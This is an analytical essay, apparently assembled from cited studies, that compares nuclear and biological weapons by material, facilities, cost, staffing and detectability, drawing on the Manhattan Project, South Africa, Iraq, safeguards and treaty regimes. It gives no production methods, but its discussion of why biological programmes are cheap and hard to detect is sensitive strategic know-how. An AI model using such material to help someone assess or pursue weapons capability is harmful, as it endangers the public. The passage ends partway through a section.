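# Why biological weapons need less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and how cheaper biotechnology changes the threat from individuals

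## What are the two kinds of weapon, and what does infrastructure mean for each?

Nuclear weapons destroy by suddenly releasing energy from atomic nuclei. Biological weapons harm people, animals or plants by spreading disease organisms or natural poisons. The United Nations counts both as weapons of mass destruction because of what they can do, but making them requires different infrastructure. A nuclear weapon needs material that only large, costly and conspicuous facilities can produce. A biological weapon starts from organisms that reproduce, and ordinary laboratories have the equipment and skills for working with such organisms.

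Infrastructure here means the materials, buildings, equipment, energy, staff and organisation needed to make a weapon. It is broadly right that biological weapons need less of it than nuclear weapons, but the claim can mislead because people apply it to very different events and attackers. The discussion below covers scale, cost and outcomes, and gives no methods.

### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

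Every nuclear weapon depends on fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction in which splitting nuclei cause others to split. The two materials in common use are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction, according to a technical appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Enrichment raises that share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has historically classed uranium as directly usable in weapons once the share reaches 20 per cent, and weapon makers usually enrich it to above 90 per cent. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which a separate plant then has to extract from the used fuel. *The 2025 update on fissile material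 stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that the world held about 1,810 tonnes of the two materials combined at the start of 2025.

Nuclear weapons also have a threshold. Without a minimum amount of fissile material, the "critical mass", there is no nuclear explosion. In its 1993 study *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research agency of the US Congress, wrote that the lethality of chemical and biological weapons is roughly proportional to the amount of agent, whereas a nuclear weapon produces no yield until its makers have met every condition. A biological effort that falls well short of its aims may therefore still hurt someone, while a nuclear programme that gets nine-tenths of the way has no nuclear explosive.

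### Biological weapons, pathogens and toxins

A biological weapon generally has two parts, an agent that does the harm and a means of delivering it, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *Biological weapons*. The agent may be a pathogen, a microorganism or virus that causes disease, or a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces or that chemists have copied. Toxins are non-living molecules that do not replicate in the body, as the political scientist Gregory Koblentz notes in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004). A toxin can therefore harm only the people it reaches directly. In this respect it resembles a chemical weapon, and the law treats it as something of a borderline case. *Convention on the Prohibition of … Toxin Weapons* (2021), a UN note by the jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov on the treaty that bans biological weapons, places synthetic toxins close to the scope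 of the separate treaty on chemical weapons.

Only some pathogens are contagious. Measles passes from person to person, but people catch tetanus from the environment and don't pass it on. Epidemiologists measure this spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If R is 2, one case leads to two, and the tenth round of infection brings about a thousand new cases. If R is one half, an outbreak that starts with one case soon dies out, and averages two cases in total. R depends on the pathogen, but also on how many people are already immune, how closely people live together and how quickly health services respond.

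Almost everything used to make biological weapons is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine has much of what a weapons laboratory would need. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since any state that runs a power reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce fissile material, but there are not many nuclear sites to watch. The appendix to Kristensen and Korda lists 23 significant enrichment sites worldwide, some of them idle or of uncertain status. Far too many laboratories can grow microorganisms for anyone to compile a similar list.

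### Three outcomes that people confuse

In 1948 a United Nations commission put lethal biological weapons in the same class as atomic explosives, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. According to Tuzmukhamedov, UN practice later reaffirmed that definition. It makes legal sense, but it encourages people to think of "a biological weapon" as a single thing roughly on a par with an atomic bomb. The term covers at least three different outcomes, which require very different infrastructure.

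One kind of weapon is a state arsenal with reliable delivery. The nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's count. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and some 4,012 of those were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. These arsenals need storage sites, crews, maintenance and a chain of command, because a government wants weapons that will work on order, against a target of its choice, years after they were made. A government that wanted a biological arsenal would have the same requirements. It would also have to accept drawbacks that Koblentz lists: biological weapons act with a delay, their effects are uncertain, and they may infect the side that uses them. A biological arsenal needs less infrastructure in the sense that it costs much less than a nuclear one, on the published estimates, but it still takes a large organisation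 rather than just a laboratory.

An attacker who wants **a single attack that causes many casualties** needs the weapon to work only once, and doesn't need stockpiles or military reliability. Koblentz judges biological terrorism to be generally less sophisticated and less demanding than military use, which is surely correct. However, "biological terrorism" covers attacks of every size. The letters posted to US media outlets and Senate offices in 2001 killed five people and infected another seventeen. They caused enormous shock, but the toll was nowhere near that of a nuclear explosion, which can destroy a whole city and potentially kill millions, according to UNODA's *Nuclear weapons*. People who could never build a nuclear weapon could plainly carry out a biological attack of some kind, but this gives little support to the much stronger claim that they could carry out one on the scale of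 a nuclear attack.

A contagious pathogen can cause an epidemic that spreads by itself. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to this, because fallout drifts and decays but does not multiply. If a pathogen takes hold with R above 1, each new round of cases requires nothing more from the attacker. OTA's rule of thumb that harm is proportional to amount then no longer holds, and the size of a facility becomes a poor guide to the size of the danger. This is the outcome people fear most from individuals, but it also has the strictest conditions. Toxins cannot produce it, nor can pathogens that do not pass between people, and even a pathogen that does may fail to establish itself. The attacker also cannot control where an epidemic spreads. As UNODA points out, such diseases would not stay within national borders, so they could reach the attacker's own country, family or supporters. That gives most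 governments and political movements a strong reason to avoid them, but it is a much weaker reason for somebody who wants indiscriminate harm.

### The possible attackers

Whether infrastructure is a barrier depends on what an attacker already has, so the type of attacker matters as much as the type of weapon.

- A *state* has tax revenue, territory, universities and the power to keep secrets by law.
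- An *organised group*, such as a terrorist organisation or a militant sect, has members, money and some division of labour, and can keep an effort going when one person leaves.
- A *small group* is a handful of people with no standing organisation behind them.
- A *lone actor* is one person who plans and attempts an attack without an organisation. Some studies count very small groups under this heading too, which can change their totals.
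- An *insider* has professional access to pathogens, equipment or nuclear material.

Insiders overlap with the other categories, since they may act alone, belong to a group or serve a state, but they still need a category of their own. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 article on a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in defining biosecurity risk to include deliberate misuse of a laboratory's biological material by "someone inside or outside of a lab". An outsider has to build or buy a capability, while an insider can use an institution's, along with years of training that the institution may have paid for. The term "lone actor" is therefore ambiguous, because an amateur at home and a senior researcher with a grudge are both individuals, but only the amateur lacks infrastructure. In the nuclear case, an employee of an enrichment plant works on only one stage of a very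 long process, and no single civilian workplace brings together everything that a bomb requires.

How much weight to give each type depends partly on how many separate things an attacker has to get right. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps and assumes that powerful actors are rare and weak ones common. When the chain has many steps, the likeliest culprit in the model is still a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become more likely culprits. This result comes from assumptions about how power and success are distributed, not from a record of attacks, so it doesn't show how many steps a real attack involves. It does explain why a technology that removes a step could matter more than one that only makes a step cheaper.

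### Five points of comparison

Infrastructure is too broad to measure directly, so the table compares five narrower things for a state programme: material, facilities, money, people, and visibility to outsiders. Visibility depends on what specialists call signatures, observable traces such as a distinctive building or emission that can reveal a weapons programme. The comparison is rough, and its entries on material, facilities, money and people follow OTA.

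| | Nuclear weapon | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, very hard to obtain | Organisms that occur in nature and reproduce, or toxins |
| Facilities | Enrichment plant, or reactor and separation plant | Equipment with wide commercial uses |
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the least | A small fraction of that |
| People | Many kinds of expert, with skilled coordination | Microbiologists, whom industry already employs in large numbers |
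| Visibility | Many signatures, above all from making the material | Few signatures that set it apart from legitimate work |

OTA was writing in 1993 about what states could do, and its judgements do not apply unchanged to smaller groups or individuals. The row on people shows this best. The large supply of trained microbiologists helps a government, which can hire a team of them, much more than it helps a person working alone, who must have the skills personally. Similarly, a sum that a defence ministry would hardly notice can be out of reach for an individual.

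The other caution is that visibility is a matter of degree. OTA considered the production of nuclear material the best opportunity for detecting a secret programme, but outside governments missed a large part of Iraq's before the Gulf War of 1991. Biological weapons facilities are hard to find, and UNODA warns that even after an outbreak it would be hard to determine whether the cause was natural, accidental or deliberate. After a nuclear explosion it would be clear what had happened, though there may be considerable doubt about who was responsible.

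### The two treaties

The law also reflects these differences in material and visibility. The main nuclear agreement is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). States that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to make or acquire one. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on weapons or help others get them, and all parties agree to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 governments took part in the treaty's review conference in May 2026, which ended without consensus (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026).

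The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, goes further by forbidding its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological or toxin weapons, with no exempt class of states. It has 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The BWC does not list banned organisms. In Tuzmukhamedov's summary, its prohibition depends on type, quantity and purpose, so the same culture can be lawful in one laboratory and a violation in another. The BWC also has no inspectors, a gap that UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised again in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

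Both treaties bind governments, so they restrict private groups and lone actors only through what governments do at home. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its own territory. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 barred states from giving any support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

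## Why does a nuclear weapon need an industrial base?

Fissile material accounts for most of the cost of a first nuclear weapon. Even skilled physicists cannot produce a nuclear explosion without a critical mass of this material, which comes only from enrichment plants or from reactors and their separation plants. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study of US policy, concludes that no non-state actor (a person or group without government backing) could build and run such plants.

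The required size of the industry is less clear, because past programmes differed enormously. The first programme took about half a million people. South Africa later built six weapons with a weapons staff of a few hundred, using uranium from a state enrichment plant.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. It had spent about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or some $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. The historian Alex Wellerstein works through the same figures in a blog post, *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

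| Part of the project | Cost, in dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
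| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced fissile material. That share appears to include the central utilities at Oak Ridge, but the enrichment plants and Hanford still come to about 74 per cent without them. Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, accounts for 4 per cent.

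Nearly three-quarters of the total was for plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases rather than day-to-day running. The cost per bomb therefore depends on how many are built. Brookings divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four bombs produced and gets $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars, but the factories remained, so the next bomb cost far less. A government can spread the price of an enrichment plant over a whole arsenal, while a group that wants only one weapon still has to pay for the whole plant.

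Staffing was just as lopsided. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment at 125,310 in June 1944, with a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos. Turnover was so high that about half a million people, or one American in 250, probably worked on the project before the end of the war, though this estimate comes from hiring records and may count some people twice. Wellerstein also cites research by Cameron Reed that puts the plants' electricity use at around 0.9 per cent of all US generation, which is well below some popular claims but still a large share for one project.

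Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein argues that wartime Germany failed to build one much more because its work never grew from laboratory research into an industrial programme than because its physicists made mistakes. Even in the United States, the bomb designers had to wait for factories to produce the material. Los Alamos opened in early 1943, and there was not enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* (2025).

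The science is still hard. Recruiting a few people with rare expertise can be as difficult as building a factory, even though their salaries are small beside a construction budget. The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to the minimum a nuclear weapons programme needs, because it was rushed and was the first of its kind. Nobody knew which method would work, so it paid for three enrichment technologies and for plutonium production as well. People working on later programmes at least knew that a bomb was possible.

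### What later programmes spent

In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) estimated that the cheapest programme capable of producing one nuclear bomb a year would cost about $200 million, if the state worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger, secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much ($2 billion to $10 billion) and might still fail or be discovered. OTA's range doesn't show how much of the extra cost comes from secrecy and how much from size. By comparison, OTA put the cost of a large biological arsenal at under $10 million.

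Iraq ran a large secret nuclear programme under Saddam Hussein. OTA thought that Iraq had spent 10 to 20 times the minimum, which on OTA's own baseline would be $2 billion to $4 billion. *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, a 1992 article in the magazine Physics Today, valued the equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The two estimates don't agree, and both are best read as orders of magnitude. Like the Americans, the Iraqis followed several routes at once because they didn't know which would succeed. They also relied heavily on foreign help, and *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program*, another 1992 article, describes purchasing networks in Europe, North America and Asia. After a decade Iraq still had no bomb, but UN inspectors found an enrichment factory that had put it 18 to 30 months away from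 having enough material for one.

South Africa got much further with far fewer resources. It completed six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the NPT in 1991. According to Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million, which is roughly OTA's minimum. The dollar figure is probably too low because Stumpf converted at the 1995 exchange rate, and the rand had lost much of its value since the early 1980s.

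The most detailed account of staffing in South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1994), from the Institute for Science and International Security. In the early 1980s the state arms company employed about 100 people on the weapons, of whom only about 20 built the devices. By 1989 the workforce had risen to 300, about half of them directly involved in weapons work. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives a somewhat higher peak of about 400, and a total of about 1,000 over the programme's life.

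A terrorist group could muster twenty people, but those twenty relied on uranium from a plant that a separate state corporation had begun building in 1971. The plant's output limited the pace of the rest of the program. South Africa finished its first device in 1977 but did not have enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon until November 1979. By then a fault had shut the plant down, and the flow of weapons material did not resume until July 1981. From 1982 the new workshop built less than one device a year, which, as Stumpf notes, matched the output of the enrichment plant.

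South Africa also had a long head start. It mined uranium, had set up an atomic energy board in 1948, and sent staff to Europe and the United States for training in the 1950s and 1960s. The $200 million was what weapons cost a country that already had all of this. Stumpf concludes that enrichment and simple weapons are within the means of "a reasonably advanced industrialised country", and that Iraq's huge spending gives a false impression of safety. That seems right, and the barrier for states is much lower than the Manhattan Project suggests, but the South African case gives little reason to think it has fallen for anyone else.

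### Why plants are visible and material can be counted

South Africa's two main facilities also show that an enrichment plant is harder to hide than a weapons assembly building. The government announced the enrichment plant in 1970, because too many people knew about the project to keep it secret, and claimed that its purpose was commercial. Foreign governments widely suspected otherwise, although they did not know when the plant began to make weapons material or how much it made. South Africa assembled the weapons in a plain building on a vehicle-testing site, behind a sign that read "Workshop". Albright describes the building as essentially invisible to foreign intelligence. A Soviet satellite spotted the country's nuclear test site in 1977, and international pressure forced South Africa to abandon it. But a state can skip testing, so plants that make weapons material remain the best sign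 of a weapons programme for outsiders to look for.

According to OTA, the mere existence of a plant outside safeguards would probably indicate an illegal weapons programme, because states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards when they join the NPT. The exception is military work unrelated to weapons, such as fuel for naval reactors.

Safeguards are largely bookkeeping. IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material that has entered a plant with what has left and what remains, and they investigate any gap. This works best at reactors, where the fuel comes in separate items that they can count. It is harder at enrichment and reprocessing plants because they handle material in bulk, and small measurement errors add up.

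In South Africa, the IAEA had to account for uranium retrospectively, going back 20 years or more. Its inspectors spent 21 months checking the enrichment plant's operating records against the uranium the government had declared. The main difficulty was the waste, which filled more than 270 cylinders. This depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 in total than the weapons material did, and nobody had measured the cylinders' contents precisely. In September 1992 the agency reported an apparent discrepancy, according to Barletta and Ellington. A year later it found that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Such accounting can evidently catch a large diversion, but it gives less assurance about a small one.

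World totals are even less certain because much of the material is in military stocks that international inspectors don't see. IPFM puts the total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. An earlier IPFM estimate, which the National Academies quote, had a margin of about 125 tonnes either way for the uranium. Detection had already failed in Iraq, and OTA warned in 1993 that newer enrichment technology could make plants smaller, cheaper and harder to detect from a distance.

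### Could a group steal or buy the material?

All of this assumes that a group has to make its own fissile material. A group that stole it, or bought it from a thief, would need no enrichment plant or reactor and would leave few of the signs that reveal a state programme. OTA acknowledged that buying fissile material on the black market could be many times cheaper than producing it. The National Academies, citing work that the Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn co-wrote in 2006, judge that a group with stolen highly enriched uranium might be able to make a crude nuclear device. If so, the need for an industrial base protects against nuclear terrorism only as long as existing fissile material is kept secure.

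The political scientist John Mueller thinks this fear is badly overblown. According to a rebuttal published by Harvard's Belfer Center, he claims that people exaggerate the nuclear intentions and abilities of groups like al-Qaeda, that the chance of a terrorist group producing an atomic bomb is "vanishingly small", and that an "atomic obsession" has led governments into counterproductive policies. He argues that a group would face many organisational and technical hurdles, and he doubts that a true black market in nuclear material exists. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the same position in 2022 and cautioned that measures against proliferation, such as wars and sanctions, can do great damage themselves.

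In *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, Bunn, Roth and Tobey (2019) warned of growing stockpiles in unstable regions and important weaknesses in security at storage sites. They argued that the risk of nuclear terrorism will probably grow if protection doesn't keep pace with the threat.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bunn is concerned with what a capable group could do if it got hold of the material, while Mueller estimates the chance that a group gets through every stage, including getting the material. The overall chance could be small and still depend heavily on locks, guards and inventories.

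The record so far partly supports Mueller. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear explosive. In 1993 OTA found no reliable evidence that militarily significant amounts of weapons material had been smuggled out of the former Soviet Union. The IAEA's database lists 4,626 incidents of material outside regulatory control from 1993 to 2025, but only 359 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). In 2024, three of 147 incidents were likely to involve either, and another 21 were unclear (IAEA, 2025). The database covers every kind of radioactive material, most of which is useless for a bomb, so the large total is very weak evidence about nuclear weapons.

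Decades without an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is low, though. If the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack were 1% a year, there would still be about a 70% chance of going 35 years without one. There have also been near misses. In November 2007, four armed men broke into South Africa's Pelindaba site, which stores weapons-grade uranium. They got into a control room, shot a worker and escaped, while guards stopped a second group elsewhere on the site. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that the intruders took no uranium. Nobody has established what they wanted, so the break-in is better evidence about the site's security than about terrorist demand for uranium.

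Efforts to guard this material have had mixed results. Four summits between 2010 and 2016 drew more than 50 heads of government, and 15 countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) describes how attention has since faded. Only two more countries have given up their stocks since 2016, and an IAEA conference in 2024 failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration. About 22 countries still hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. Stocks of highly enriched uranium are slowly falling, but stocks of separated civilian plutonium grew by more than 17 tonnes in the few years after 2020, according to the National Academies.

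The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), a non-profit that scores countries on nuclear security, found that security was getting worse for the first time in the places with the most to protect. Of the 46 countries and Taiwan that have nuclear facilities, 25 lacked even a basic rule that staff must report suspicious behaviour. Such a rule matters because an employee with access to the material has far fewer obstacles to overcome than an armed gang trying to break in.

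Nuclear material is easier to steal during a conflict or on the road, Neakrase notes, and people with access to it may be open to bribes. Iran reportedly moved its highly enriched uranium before the attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025. In 2026 Bunn discussed on the American television programme 60 Minutes what it would take for the United States to secure that uranium. The only binding treaty that requires countries to physically protect nuclear material and facilities comes up for review in 2027.

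## Why can a biological weapon be made with so much less?

A biological programme needs no equivalent of an enrichment plant, and it can draw most of its equipment and staff from medicine and industry. Biological weapons therefore cost much less than nuclear ones, although the best-known estimates of the difference are much less well supported than the general argument.

### Where the saving comes from

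An enrichment plant can only separate out the uranium-235 already present in natural uranium, which is about 7 kilograms per tonne. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a biological programme needs very little starting material. Twenty rounds of division turn one bacterium into about a million, and the grower can keep some of the culture to start again. Viruses multiply only inside living cells. Obtaining a dangerous pathogen can still be difficult, because many governments restrict who may keep one.

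Reproduction also rules out the kind of accounting that nuclear safeguards depend on, which works only because uranium does not multiply. Inspectors who measure a living culture in a laboratory learn very little about how much was there a month earlier.

Just as important, ordinary industry already has much of what a biological weapon requires. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), written by fourteen experts from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, found that growing agents takes expertise similar to that of a vaccine industry and, to a lesser extent, a fermentation industry, and that existing plants could be adapted. A country that trains doctors, makes vaccines and brews beer therefore already has many of the people and much of the equipment for a weapons programme. Cost estimates for biological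 weapons are low partly because they count only what a government would have to add. South Africa's $200 million nuclear programme looks cheap for a similar reason, because it built on an existing uranium industry, but very few countries have one, while almost all have hospitals and microbiologists.

This also makes the technology harder to control. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that governments can best slow a weapons programme at the steps that are difficult or slow to master without outside help, and that controls work poorly on steps that rely on widely available equipment. Its *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) traces the basic technologies behind nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the two world wars, so an export ban aimed only at the most advanced equipment would miss much of what matters.

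Contagion also reduces the amount of an agent that an attacker has to produce. The United Nations experts illustrated this with natural outbreaks. During the influenza pandemic of 1957, Czechoslovakia, a country of about 14 million people, recorded 1.5 million patients, and the true number was probably 2.5 million. In New York in 1947, one smallpox patient started an outbreak in which twelve people fell ill and two died. In Moscow in 1960, another smallpox patient started an outbreak that led to 46 cases and three deaths.

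The two smallpox outbreaks stayed small because the health services responded on an enormous scale. New York revaccinated more than 5 million people within a month, and in Moscow 5,500 teams vaccinated more than 6 million in a week. A tiny source can start a pandemic or cause only a few dozen cases, and the authorities' response strongly influences which happens.

Finally, a small facility with ordinary equipment gives few outward signs of weapons work. A satellite photograph of a building with a few fermenters inside is almost no evidence of a weapons program, whereas a photograph of an enrichment plant is some evidence, even if the owner says the plant is for electricity. U Thant, the UN Secretary-General who commissioned the 1969 study, thought control and inspection were much more difficult because biological weapons could be made in small laboratories or factories. Governments have often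 misjudged what their rivals were doing, and Koblentz notes that US experts were surprised by some of what Iraq and the Soviet Union had chosen to produce.

### The 20-to-1 ratio

The table shows OTA's 1993 comparison of state programmes. OTA's summary table had no entry for visibility, so the last row is based on OTA's discussion of monitoring and, for biological weapons, on the overlap with commercial equipment.

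| | Nuclear weapon | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Uranium ore is widely available, but bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are not | Organisms occur in nature and multiply |
| Facilities | Plants that are costly and challenging to build and run, some of them large and heavy users of power | Equipment in wide commercial use; small plants can have a large output |
| Money | About $200 million for one bomb a year, made openly; 10 to 50 times as much for a larger, secret programme | Possibly less than $10 million for enough agent to fill a large arsenal |
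| People | Many kinds of expert, and skilful integration of their work | Industrial microbiologists, who are widely available |
| Visibility | Making the material gives off many signatures, and an unsafeguarded plant is suspicious in itself | Ordinary equipment gives little away |

The nuclear figure of $200 million is at least 20 times the biological figure, since $10 million is an upper limit. However, the two figures do not measure the same thing.

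First, the two figures cover different outputs. The nuclear figure pays for one bomb a year, the smallest programme that makes sense, while the biological figure pays for a large stock. The nuclear figure also assumes that the bomb is built in the open, which hardly any government could now do. On this count the ratio of 20 to 1 is too low, and using OTA's range for a larger, secret programme raises it to between 200 and 1,000 to 1.

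Both estimates cover only production, so they overstate the gap between the two weapons. OTA dealt separately with weaponization, the work of turning the product into a usable weapon. That work is demanding for nuclear weapons too, but OTA placed the principal challenge of a biological programme after production, in keeping the agent effective through storage and delivery. The estimates therefore compare the easier part of making a biological weapon, at $10 million, with the harder part of making a nuclear one, at $200 million.

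General inflation since 1993 doesn't change the ratio between the two figures. US consumer prices have slightly more than doubled, so the adjusted sums would be roughly $450 million and $23 million. The ratio would change if one technology's price changed relative to the other's, and there is no reason to think that the prices of laboratory equipment and enrichment plants have changed at the same rate.

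Iraq offers a fairer comparison, because the same government ran both kinds of programme at around the same time. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, cited by Koblentz, put the cost of Iraq's biological programme at $100 million to $200 million. Published estimates for the nuclear programme run from $2 billion to $10 billion. The ratio is therefore between 10 and 100, which is consistent with 20 to 1. But the biological programme cost at least ten times OTA's $10 million, so the production estimate seems to be a poor guide to what a government spends. The agency thought Iraq could have had a significant capability for less than $100 million without so much duplication.

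Other figures are lower. According to Koblentz, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the defence department, spent $1.6 million in 1999 building a small facility that could produce biological agents. The money paid for a facility, not a weapon, and the agency had the backing of the world's richest military. The figure gives some indication of equipment prices, but little indication of what a person without that backing could do.

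The low cost of attack is most troubling when set against the cost of defence. Koblentz reports that the US programme to vaccinate soldiers against a single disease had cost more than $250 million over six years, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the course. Developing a new vaccine cost $300 million to $400 million and typically took eight to ten years. In 1969 the United Nations experts estimated that civil defence against chemical and biological attack would cost a developed country of 100 million to 200 million people more than $15 billion to $25 billion, with no assurance of full protection. Koblentz calls his comparisons somewhat crude, but in all of them defence costs more than attack. However, much of a country's spending on hospitals and disease surveillance would be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked it.

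### What a full capability costs

In the foreword to the 1969 study, U Thant repeated an earlier statement that chemical and biological weapons could be made "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly", and that almost all countries might have access to them. The study's experts, however, concluded that such weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". A newspaper report of 4 July 1969, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, highlighted the experts' conclusion, but U Thant's view is much closer to how people talk about biological weapons today.

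The difference depends largely on which costs are counted. Existing industries could grow the agent, but the United Nations experts also expected considerable costs for transport and storage, which require special conditions and strict safety and security precautions, and for testing in laboratories and outdoors. Delivery would cost more still, since a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. Organising delivery on a large or sophisticated scale could be "economically disastrous for many countries".

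They also argued that a government would have to pay for all this on top of its ordinary forces, because no country could entrust its security to chemical and biological weapons alone. This is the main reason the weapons were not a cheap substitute. The experts did not deny that they were cheaper than nuclear weapons, and wrote that by comparison the burden of acquiring, storing and testing them "might not seem excessive".

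The United Nations table shows a much narrower gap than OTA's estimates. It puts the cost of a substantial independent capability, including research, development and production plants, at $5 billion to $10 billion for nuclear weapons and $1 billion to $5 billion for biological ones. By these estimates, a nuclear capability costs between one and ten times as much as a biological one.

The UN's biological estimate is far higher than OTA's $10 million. US prices roughly quadrupled between 1969 and 1993, so the UN range would be about $4 billion to $20 billion in 1993 dollars, at least 400 times OTA's figure. Changes in technology over those 24 years seem unlikely to explain so large a difference. The UN experts were pricing the sort of capability a major power might want, including its own research base, while OTA was pricing a stock of agent. Iraq's programme falls between the two.

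The relevant estimate depends on what the attacker wants. A government that wants a dependable military weapon should expect to pay far more than OTA's figure. A group planning a single attack does not need bombers, test ranges or a research institute, and the United Nations experts acknowledged in a footnote that individual weapons could be made without the full investment. They thought any developing country could acquire a limited capability, either by developing a rudimentary one itself or by getting a more sophisticated one from another state. A biological attack therefore need not cost billions. But an individual could not simply buy a weapon for OTA's $10 million, which is an estimate for states, because practical skill is hard to buy.

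### The one-dollar claim

A more dramatic comparison, repeated for decades, puts the cost of an attack on civilians at $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Writers usually credit it to a 1969 UN panel. Koblentz cites page 40 of that year's UN report, but adds in a footnote that the method behind the figures is unknown.

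Page 40 of the New York edition describes particular diseases and their treatment, and gives no prices. Koblentz cites a Geneva edition, so the page numbers may differ. But the report's table of costs gives only totals for whole programmes, not costs per square kilometre, and the economics chapter's passages on producing and delivering biological weapons don't include the figure either. Perhaps one of the experts gave the numbers elsewhere. No primary source showing the calculation has turned up, so for now the claim is best treated as hearsay.

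Writers have also changed it in the retelling. Koblentz describes the sums as the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre, an odd unit that may not be equivalent to the cost of attacking a square kilometre. A fact sheet from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will gives the same four numbers and credits them only to "one analysis". In *Global urban threats*, an article for the news agency UPI, Salhani (2009) dropped nuclear weapons from the list, assigned their $800 figure to nerve gas, and remarked that inflation might have raised the prices over 40 years.

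Even if they came from a sound source, the figures would be little help in judging infrastructure. The United Nations table lists the area affected by a one-megaton nuclear bomb as up to 300 square kilometres. At $800 per square kilometre, that comes to at most $240,000, yet the same table puts the cost of developing and producing this kind of weapon at $5 billion or more. The $800 evidently leaves out the factories, and the $1 presumably does too, so the comparison can't show whether somebody could build the weapon.

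Dividing cost by area also exaggerates the advantage of biological weapons. The United Nations experts estimated that a biological attack by a single bomber might affect up to 100,000 square kilometres, more than 300 times the area for the nuclear bomb. They assumed a totally unprotected population, ignored environmental factors and called the basis of the comparison "rather artificial". Elsewhere they cautioned that the area of effective exposure might be much smaller. If the true area were a hundredth of the maximum, the cost per square kilometre would be a hundred times higher, and nobody knows which area the $1 figure is based on.

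### What the lower cost does not buy

The properties that make biological weapons cheap also make them poorly suited to military use. A nuclear explosion does its damage within seconds, over an area that planners can estimate in advance, whereas a biological attack takes days to show any effect and leaves buildings and equipment intact. Koblentz adds that biological weapons are sensitive to the weather and could cause long-term contamination, though he thinks careful planning could compensate for most of the drawbacks.

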